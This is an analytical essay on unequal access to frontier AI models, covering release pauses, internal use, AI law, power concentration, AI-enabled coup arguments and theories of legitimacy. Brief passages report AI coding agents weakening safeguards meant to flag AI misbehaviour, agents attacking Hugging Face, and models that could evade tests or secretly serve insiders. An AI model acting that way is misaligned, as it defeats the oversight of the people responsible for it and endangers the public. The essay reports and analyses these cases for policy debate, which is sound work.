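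These are one side's allegations, but OpenAI acknowledged the incident in its September report. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. None of these problems depended on the public having access to a model.

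### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies must slow down enough to be safe. He also set out what Anthropic had done voluntarily:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It gave no end date.
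- It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful.

Press reports differed on what Anthropic was delaying. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to a model's release. But Amodei's essay applies them to pretraining, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a training delay. Amodei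 wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

Pausing releases alone would widen the gap between staff and public access, because employees could keep using models that customers can't use. The limits on internal use narrow it, but the 14-day wait does so only slightly. If the public got a model 60 days after the staff did, Anthropic would still have 46 days to use it for capabilities research while nobody else could.

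Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can do other work in the meantime. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI's reinforcement learning teams gave to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Anthropic's delay concerns a different stage of training, but its researchers and computers can also do other work.

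Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, doubts this strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a faster race, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage.

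Anthropic also now lets staff from the testing groups METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access like an employee's. This is a sign of sincerity, but no law requires Anthropic to keep the arrangement, so its value depends on whether the company would tolerate an embarrassing report.

### The checks that come with release

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that a company could automate its AI research out of public view. The company might then lose control of the systems doing the research, or gain great power before outsiders noticed.

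Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders lose information about a model when a company uses it only internally. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Companies often fix problems after they become public. A model used only internally gets none of this outside scrutiny, so regulators learn mostly what the company chooses to tell them.

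They also argue that the public has a stake in internal models even if every released model is safe, because today's internal models help determine what the next public ones can do and how soon they arrive. Regulators in other dangerous industries get involved earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing a drug on people.

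Internal use has its own safeguards. The users are employees whom the company knows and can dismiss, and they are far fewer than its customers. Employees can also talk to outsiders, as the Axios report shows. But these safeguards are aimed at people who misuse a model, and are weaker against a model that misbehaves while its users follow the rules.

### What the law covers

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use explicitly, while the EU AI Act covers it less clearly.

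| | Begins when the model reaches the market | Covers internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | "Extensively" undefined; no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar public report | Similar framework and summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | As in California, plus no whistleblower protection |
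| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Detailed report on each model with systemic risk | Safety and security framework; reports of serious incidents at any stage | Boundaries untested; company judges which changes matter |

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. The largest developers must also plan for the dangers of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. Some of these duties apply once a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define the word. The company makes the first judgement about whether, for example, fifty engineers using a model every day would count.

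A company could also start using a model just after one quarterly summary and replace it before the next. The summaries don't include the underlying test results either, so state officials can't check the company's conclusions.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but also requires developers to register. Registration will show the state which companies to ask, but not which models they are using internally.

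Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper read this exemption narrowly. A model that writes code for a commercial product would probably not qualify. The harder case is a model that helps develop other models, because a company could describe all such work as research. An explanatory passage in the Act says that models with systemic risk, the most capable category, should always be subject to its duties. It is uncertain how this would apply to a model that only employees in San Francisco use.

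SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack on a website, such as the one on Hugging Face, may not qualify. California brought its case against OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### What release and secrecy each cost

When a company releases a model, attackers can use it like anyone else, except for whatever the safeguards block. Withdrawing the model later doesn't undo the damage already done. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it may be too dangerous even if only one customer in a million is malicious.

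Keeping the model internal protects well against malicious customers but offers almost no protection if the model breaks out of a test. The restriction also deprives outsiders of the model's benefits. A small software firm, for instance, has to compete with a company whose engineers have a better assistant. These losses are harder to see than an attack because nobody knows which discoveries outsiders would have made.

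A company can share some of a model's benefits without releasing it, by publishing its proofs or using it to repair other people's software. Sharing knowledge about the model is harder. Independent researchers would need to test it to learn how it fails, and until they can, the public debate about AI safety is largely about older models. Outside evaluators can provide some of this knowledge if the company lets them publish what they find. Without those findings, a mathematician can check every line of the model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still not know how many other problems the model failed to solve.

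## Does unequal access concentrate power?

A company whose staff use a better AI model than anyone else can buy has an advantage, but this changes little if rivals catch up within weeks. Power becomes more concentrated when the advantage lasts or grows, and when it lets the company decide things that other people used to decide for themselves.

Unequal access could concentrate power in four ways. The gatekeeper's lead may grow because the technology helps improve itself. Outsiders may come to need the gatekeeper's permission for important parts of their work. They may also lose the means to check what the gatekeeper tells them. Finally, the technology may replace people who could once have refused to cooperate.

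### A lead that feeds itself

Older technologies rarely widened their owner's lead. Accurate GPS receivers don't help a military build its next satellites, and GCHQ's secret lead in public-key cryptography didn't last. AI could be different, because companies use their best models to write code and run experiments to develop the next ones.

An example with invented assumptions shows what such a lead would require. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

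Suppose a company uses each new model for three months before releasing it, and its rivals' best models are only as good as the ones it has released. If models improve by 14 points a year, the company leads by 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points, and the lead stays constant as long as everyone improves at the same rate. But if using the better model makes the company's research 20 percent faster than its rivals', it gains 16.8 points a year while they gain 14, so its lead grows by 2.8 points a year.

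| Hypothetical case | Lead at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release delay only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Research also 20% faster | 3.5 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Extra speed grows with the lead | 3.5 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 38.6 |
| Research 20% faster, but rivals copy | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

If the extra speed grows with the lead (20 percent at 3.5 points, 40 percent at 7 and so on), the company's lead keeps widening. If rivals copy the company by reading its papers, hiring its staff and studying its released models, they might close the gap at a rate of half its size per year. The lead then levels off at 5.6 points, where rivals recover the same 2.8 points a year that the company gains.

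The lead grows only under the assumption that internal use speeds up this company more than its rivals' own unreleased models speed them up. The release delay does not make it grow. If every leading company became 20 percent faster, none would pull ahead of the others. The public would fall only slightly further behind, because three months of progress would be worth 4.2 points instead of 3.5.

There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up some of the work of building AI models, but very little evidence that it helps one company more than another. OpenAI's agents now finish far more research tasks alone than they did in March. Epoch AI, an outside group, also found signs of a speed-up. It estimated that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged "very-high-effort" code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. But Anthropic's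 staff report large gains too, and writing more code is only part of building a better model.

### How long leads have lasted

Individual models now stay at the top for much less time than they used to, whereas we would expect a company's time at the top to grow if its lead reinforced itself. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

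Counting models makes the race look more open than counting companies does, because a company can replace its own leading model. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) set a new record on Epoch's index, and ten of them were OpenAI's. Twelve of these models replaced an earlier leader, but only five moved the lead to a different company. From April to November 2025, OpenAI held first place for seven months with four successive models. Google then took the lead, OpenAI won it back within a month, and Anthropic took it in June 2026, so even the strongest company repeatedly lost its lead.

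The ranking also leaves out models that outsiders couldn't test. Epoch's list of record holders goes from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to Claude Fable 5 in June, without Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already sharing with its Glasswing partners. A company could be well ahead in private while the public ranking changed every few weeks.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) finds lively competition between model developers across the whole market. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. Eight developers had reached what the OECD calls the economic frontier, up from two about three years earlier, and they typically stayed on it for only a few months. However, this frontier is made up of the best model available at each price,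 so a developer can reach it with a cheap model that is far from the strongest.

The OECD is more worried about the inputs to AI development. Three companies had 74 percent of the global cloud computing market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the chips that most AI developers use. A new developer may compete hard with the established ones while renting its computers from one of them.

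The need to recover costs also limits how long a company can hold a model back. Dean Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that every week of delay shortens this "narrow window". A company could make up the loss by building its own products with the model, but those products would have to sell quickly.

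### Substitutes from other suppliers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, though estimates vary. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so four months may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

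Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

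The institute warned that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 much weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so they are also the main foreign substitute for American models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. That average is longer than the 90 days some experts gave in the dispute over the NSA's reported pause. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a difference of about four and a half months at the usual pace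 of progress.

### Needing the gatekeeper's permission

A gatekeeper gets more power from controlling access when the next-best option is worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a bank gets 100 units of value a year from a restricted model and would get 85 from an open one. The company that controls the restricted model can demand up to 15 units' worth of money or obedience before the bank does better to leave. If switching would cost the bank another 20 units, the company can demand up to 35. That limit rises as the bank builds more of its work around the restricted model, even if the open model improves just as fast.

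According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a company's decisions start to work like public rules when people need its service to take part in economic or social life, they can't easily switch to another provider, the company makes its decisions out of public view, and nobody can effectively review them. He draws these conditions from a broad review of research and law, and he doesn't measure how often they occur together.

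Civilian GPS in the 1990s met only some of these conditions. Sailors had no say in the signal's accuracy, but the rules were public and they could buy corrections. Ukraine was in a much worse position when it lost access to American satellite images during a war. Private reviewers decide whether a power company gets access to Mythos, and the company can't appeal to anyone outside and has only weaker substitutes. It can still run its grid without the model, so it doesn't yet need the service in Marciniak's sense. That would change if attackers had such a model and only vetted defenders could match them.

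The OECD cites the restricted release of Mythos as an example of how early partnerships with large companies can give them an undue competitive advantage. It is warning about incentives and offers no figures on whether Glasswing's members won business from firms left outside. Small firms have since gained access, which weakens the concern about the original partners, but they had to apply to Anthropic for it.

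The power to refuse access also doesn't necessarily stay with the company. The US government used it in the June directive and now shares it with Anthropic for the most sensitive tier. The more people depend on a few companies, the more a government gains by controlling those companies.

### Losing the means to check

Power also depends on whether other people can show that the powerful are wrong. Reporters could count the damage to American bases in the Iran war largely because Iran published its own images. An official faces less pressure to correct a claim that nobody can check, and voters can't hold him to account for mistakes they don't know about.

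The same problem affects AI research. Marciniak points out that university groups without industrial-scale computing may be free to study the most advanced systems but unable to reproduce or challenge claims about them. He warns that researchers may also depend on the companies they are meant to evaluate. Free computing from a company lets a university do work it couldn't otherwise afford, but also gives it a reason to choose topics that suit the company's products.

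Outsiders have sometimes corrected a gatekeeper without having access to what it used. Deep Crack's builders could expose the weakness of 56-bit keys because the cipher was public, and curl's maintainers could reject some of the flaws Anthropic reported because they could inspect the program. Outsiders could not judge the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak without seeing the technique. Restricting a technology therefore harms public debate most when the restricted thing is also the evidence. This is often true of satellite images and unreleased AI models, but it was less true of GPS, whose accuracy anyone could measure from a known spot.

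Researchers can examine an open-weight model's inner workings, publish what they find and let others repeat the test, and the developer can't withdraw their copy because it dislikes the result. Vetted access to a closed model usually doesn't give them this freedom. However, the open-weight models they can study are some months behind the best models.

### Doing without people

Rulers and executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Repression also needs a large staff. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people and used many more as informants to watch a country of 16 million.

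Encryption rules, GPS and imaging satellites had little effect on this need. Advanced AI could reduce it by reading messages, writing plans or controlling weapons without a person who might object. The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop in its dispute with the Pentagon, on surveillance and weapons, concern these jobs. If soldiers and analysts no longer do them, the supplier may be one of the few parties still able to refuse, through its contract terms. That also gives the supplier power, as Hegseth complained.

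AI companies are also starting to need fewer people for some of their own work. The public learned about the worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI because insiders talked to a reporter. A company that did most of its research with AI agents would have fewer employees who knew what was happening and could warn outsiders. This remains mostly a forecast, because in 2026 people still chose the research questions and ran the companies, and the Pentagon still depended on human soldiers.

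### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, argue that once AI surpasses people at most important tasks, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They see three main routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that pass every test but secretly serve them. Or a few insiders could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI and use it to increase their power until nobody could stop them.

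The exclusive-access argument rests on several premises:

- AI becomes better than human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.
- One project gets well ahead of the others, for example because its AI speeds up its own research or because a government merges the leading projects.
- A few people inside the project can use its strongest systems, without safeguards, and keep colleagues and the authorities from noticing.
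- They control enough computing power to run a huge number of copies, which gives them a workforce that never has to agree with them.

Unequal access matters to the argument because rivals with similar AI could detect or resist the attempt. The three therefore recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, make and enforce rules against misuse, and check their models for hidden loyalties.

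The events of 2026 support these premises to different degrees. Mythos's hacking ability largely supports the first premise for that skill, but its reported skill at finding flaws is little evidence of ability in persuasion or political strategy. AI companies do keep versions without safeguards, and outsiders know little about who may use them. The premise that one project gets well ahead has the least support, since known leads have lasted only months and rivals have kept overtaking the leader. Much of the argument depends on this premise, because three or four companies with similar systems would make it harder for any one of them to carry out a plot.

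Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 percent, according to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35 percent a year. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened, so the argument deserves more weight than the number.

### Reassessments after Mythos

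The restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 led people to revisit the argument. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum essay, focuses on coups in which plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons during a political crisis, disabling some and taking over others. The essay argues that Mythos makes such plots more plausible because a smaller group could now cause serious disruption. It supports Project Glasswing for strengthening defenders first, but objects that the project lets one private company decide whose systems deserve protection.

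This argument combines two dangers that call for opposite remedies. Small groups of outsiders gain the power to disrupt when hacking tools spread, which is a reason to restrict the tools, but insiders gain power when the tools don't spread, which is a reason to share them. The essay predicts that rivals and eventually open models will catch up, so its point about smaller groups of plotters is mainly about the tools spreading. Disruption also isn't enough for a coup, because someone who shuts down a capital's power grid still needs people to accept his orders the next day. Hacking autonomous weapons matters only once armies rely on them.

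*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, accepts that keeping out malicious users may be part of the solution. But it argues that the current restrictions give a few Silicon Valley companies more power over AI while leaving the world's computer systems unprepared. It says money and attention are going into limiting access when societies need to become harder to attack.

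Some evidence counts against the second half of this criticism. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Disclosing a flaw doesn't repair it on every user's machine, but the restricted release came with a lot of defensive work. The first half is better supported, because Anthropic chose who could do that work with Mythos.

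### When open access shifts power too

Opening a technology to everyone also changes who has power, and may give more of it to criminals or hostile states. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users or ban them, and users can often remove the model's safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users, so anyone with the model could learn about the vulnerabilities while most browsers still had them.

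Open models help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. It didn't need a rival company's approval. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

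Giving hackers better tools spreads power in one sense, since more people can do damage, but the reaction may concentrate it again. The OECD expects fear of attacks could push customers towards large companies that bundle security with their other products, and make it more expensive to leave them. Governments may also demand wider surveillance after a serious attack. If attacks became frequent enough, unrestricted access could therefore leave power more concentrated.

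The effect of restrictions on rival states depends on what those states can build themselves. Restricting Claude doesn't deprive China of strong models, although it may slow Chinese developers who would have trained on Claude's answers. Restrictions matter more to countries and armed groups with no AI industry, but they can download a Chinese model if American companies turn them away. China then gains some influence over which tools they use, but less than the seller of an online service would have, because China can't take back a downloaded model.

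### Which danger is larger

Whether unequal access concentrates power depends largely on timing. Suppose open models match a restricted model's hacking ability six months after defenders first get access to the restricted model. A bank that can find and repair its flaws in one month finishes five months before attackers can download the same ability, so the restriction has worked. A hospital that needs a year is exposed for six months unless its software suppliers do the repairs for it. Once the open models catch up, the restriction no longer keeps the ability from attackers, but the gatekeeper still decides who may use the best-supported version. If the gatekeeper has a more capable model by then, the same trade-off starts again.

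The case for restriction is therefore strongest where one attacker can harm millions, the technology can't be taken back once released, and defenders need only a limited time to prepare. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is a harder case, because defenders may need many years, if they can prepare at all. Keeping such a model from the public may be justified for much longer, and its owner's private use is also more dangerous for the same reason.

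Concern about concentrated power is strongest when the restricted technology has no good substitute, provides the main evidence for the gatekeeper's claims, and can be used by a few people without others' help. The exclusive deal for Ikonos satellite pictures of Afghanistan met the first two conditions. Encryption export rules met few of them by the late 1990s, when programmers abroad were writing strong codes and anyone could test a weak one.

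Frontier AI falls between these cases. Customers already depend on a few companies' permission to use the strongest hacking tools, and independent researchers can't check most claims about unreleased models. Neither problem requires a runaway lead. Substitutes arrive within months, which limits both problems but doesn't end them, because the wait starts again with each new model. A runaway lead would be much more serious, but there is no public evidence that one has begun. To find out, an outsider would have to compare how much each leading company's unreleased models speed up its research, and only the companies have that data.

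## When is unequal access legitimate?

A restriction can concentrate power and still be legitimate. Only courts can send people to prison, for example, and few people want to give others that power. An institution's motives don't settle whether its restriction is legitimate. It may have the right to impose a restriction it profits from, and sincerely fearing a technology may not give it the right to decide for everyone else.

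### Acceptance and justification

People use the word "legitimate" both for power that others accept and for power that is justified. For the German sociologist Max Weber, a government was legitimate if the people under it believed it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he found this definition useful because belief in an order makes people's behaviour more regular than habit or self-interest does. Many philosophers use the word for justified power, and power can be unjustified even if everyone accepts it.

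If a gatekeeper controls what people know, their acceptance of unequal access is weak evidence that it is legitimate. For example, customers can't object to an internal AI model they have never heard of.

Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, he points out, poor public relations would explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. He argues that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, whether or not they have thought about the justification. In his example, British voters still believed that parliament should represent them, but election results had drifted further from the votes cast, so the electoral system was losing legitimacy before the public complained.

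The American limit on the resolution of satellite images of Israel lost its justification in the same way once foreign companies sold sharper images, though nobody had changed their mind about the rule's purpose.

Beetham considers power legitimate when it meets three conditions. The powerful must have gained their position, and must use it, according to established rules. The powerful and their subordinates must share beliefs that justify those rules, including beliefs about where authority comes from, who is fit to hold it and what serves the general interest. Subordinates must also have shown consent through a public act, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract. The act counts even if they did it out of self-interest, and it creates obligations on both sides.

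A power can pass part of this test and fail the rest. A bank that signs Anthropic's terms to use Mythos has consented to them. Its depositors haven't consented, and neither has a small lender that couldn't get the model, though both would suffer if attackers found a flaw first.

Beetham writes as a social scientist, so he judges power by the beliefs of the society in which it is exercised. If a nation sincerely believed that its rulers should read everyone's letters, his test would give no grounds to fault them for doing so.

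### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a standard that doesn't depend on what people believe. He argued that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to it by obeying the first than by using its own judgement. Raz called this the "service conception" of authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A legitimate order also replaces the subject's own weighing of those reasons. For example, a patient who trusts a pharmacist's dosage limit doesn't weigh it against a hunch.

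Suppose a software company wants to protect its customers and has found a flaw that also affects its competitors' products. It might publish the flaw before those competitors have written their fixes. If a coordinating body is better at choosing when to publish, the company protects its customers better by obeying that body.

Raz's test requires that the reasons for a rule be the subject's own, which is difficult for many restrictions to meet. The American export rules of the 1990s served the NSA's interest in weak codes abroad. An American exporter might have shared that interest as a citizen, so the rules could have had some authority over the exporter. They had none over a Swedish member of parliament, even though they led to a weakened key in the member's software. The same restriction can therefore be legitimate towards some people and not others.

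Raz's test is hard to apply when the evidence is secret, because outsiders can't check a gatekeeper's claim that they are better off under its judgement. The 1996 panel on cryptography partly addressed this problem, since members with security clearances could compare the government's secret reasons with its public ones.

### Rules that bind the rule-maker

The rule of law separately requires the people who make and enforce rules to follow rules themselves. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller concluded that rules must be general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and that officials must act in line with them.

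Nothing on Fuller's list requires everyone to have the same rights. A published rule lets fire engines drive through red lights in an emergency, and a driver who does so at any other time breaks the rule. An exemption for the rule-maker violates the rule of law only when nothing limits it or when rule-makers invent it for their own convenience. For decades the US Congress exempted itself from several laws on pay, discrimination and safety at work that it had imposed on other employers. Congress could legislate without being exempt from safety laws, and in 1995 it applied all of these laws to itself.

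The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic fits Fuller's list badly, for reasons that have little to do with inequality. It was impossible to obey as written and singled out one company's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases.

The government hadn't published the order either. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, the former Trump official Dean Ball complained that there was "no actual policy to criticize". He compared this with how the US Food and Drug Administration rejects a medicine. A statute lists the grounds the agency may use, the agency must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal, first within the agency and then to the courts. Ball thinks the agency has many faults and doesn't want a copy of it for AI.

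### Why the police may carry guns

Great Britain bans private ownership of almost all handguns but lets some police officers carry them. Most people there accept this unequal access.

The police exemption from the gun ban is legitimate in large part because Parliament, not the police, passed the ban and decided who would be exempt. The exemption covers only police work, so an officer who used a police pistol to settle a private quarrel would be committing a crime. In England and Wales, fewer than one officer in twenty is authorised to carry a gun, and those who are must pass special training and account for each shot.

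Someone outside the police judges the officer afterwards. In September 2022 a London police marksman, Martyn Blake, shot dead an unarmed man, Chris Kaba, through the windscreen of a car. An independent body investigated, prosecutors charged Blake with murder, and a jury acquitted him in October 2024. The charge led many of his colleagues to put down their weapons in protest, but it also let ordinary citizens decide whether the police had used their exemption properly.

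The arrangement passes Raz's test too. Most people who want to be safe from armed criminals do better by leaving guns to trained officers than by buying their own, provided the officers protect them. People who think the police are a danger to them have reason to doubt that they are safer this way, and a government that ignored their complaints would weaken its case for the arrangement.

An AI company that restricts a model has some of these features. Its engineers have relevant skills, and it can fire those who misuse the model. But the company also writes the restriction, exempts its own staff and usually runs the investigation itself when something goes wrong.

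### A treaty that makes inequality a bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the same kind of exemption between states, where no parliament can grant it. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and must let international inspectors check its civilian nuclear material.

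In return, Article IV confirms every member's "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date".

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons is much more precise than the promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors can find out whether a country has diverted uranium, but the treaty sets no date for disarmament and provides no inspectors to judge whether states are negotiating in good faith. Each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can also veto any amendment. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue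 them, but it could not enforce this.

The five can point to a real fall in the world's nuclear warheads, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now. But most of the cuts came from the United States and Russia, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals has expired. It is also easy to leave a promise to negotiate unfulfilled without clearly breaking it, because each party can blame another. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in spring 2026, the United States criticised China's build-up and proposed talks among several powers. China replied that the United States was trying to shift its own responsibility onto others.

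The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the immediate cause was a sentence in the draft under which Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator" and blamed it for holding the other members hostage.

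The charge of bad faith rests more on what happened to the draft before then. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including criticism of arsenal expansion and language on no first use and on a successor to the expired treaty. The final draft also dropped the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle was part of how the other members understood the deal in 1995, when they gave up their chance to let the treaty lapse.

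Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said it was wrong for the five nuclear states to assume that others would keep their promises if the five didn't keep theirs.

Almost every country has stayed in all the same. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. An invented example shows how a government can resent the treaty and still want to keep it. Suppose a country has two hostile neighbours. Its own bomb would be worth 5 units of security, and each neighbour's bomb would cost it 4. If nobody builds one, it gets 0. If it alone does, it gets 5, but if all three do, it gets 5 − 8 = −3. If p is the probability that both neighbours would follow and otherwise neither does, leaving is worth

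5 − 8p

A country does better by staying in the treaty if the probability p that its neighbours would copy its exit is above 62.5 percent. The weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states don't affect this choice, because they threaten the country equally whether it stays or leaves. Since the choice depends on what the neighbours do, inspections help by reassuring each country that the others haven't started building weapons.

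Staying in the treaty therefore shows that governments prefer it to its collapse, but not that they find it fair. In Beetham's terms they have consented, and the five owe them something for it. The treaty also passes Raz's test for many countries, though less clearly for one that nuclear powers have attacked, such as Iran. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Iranian lawmakers were pressing for a bill to withdraw, many of them arguing that membership would "bring nothing but losses". A senior member of parliament was still calling for withdrawal in mid-November, according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Other governments reply that Iran was breaking its side of the bargain, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found that it wasn't complying with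 inspections.

### Hypocrisy

People who object to unequal access often call the gatekeeper a hypocrite, which is different from calling its rule unjustified. A hypocrite claims to hold a principle and breaks it. Police officers who carry guns aren't hypocrites, because they never claimed that nobody should. The five nuclear states aren't hypocrites for having weapons that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them keep, but they are if they claim to support disarmament and don't.

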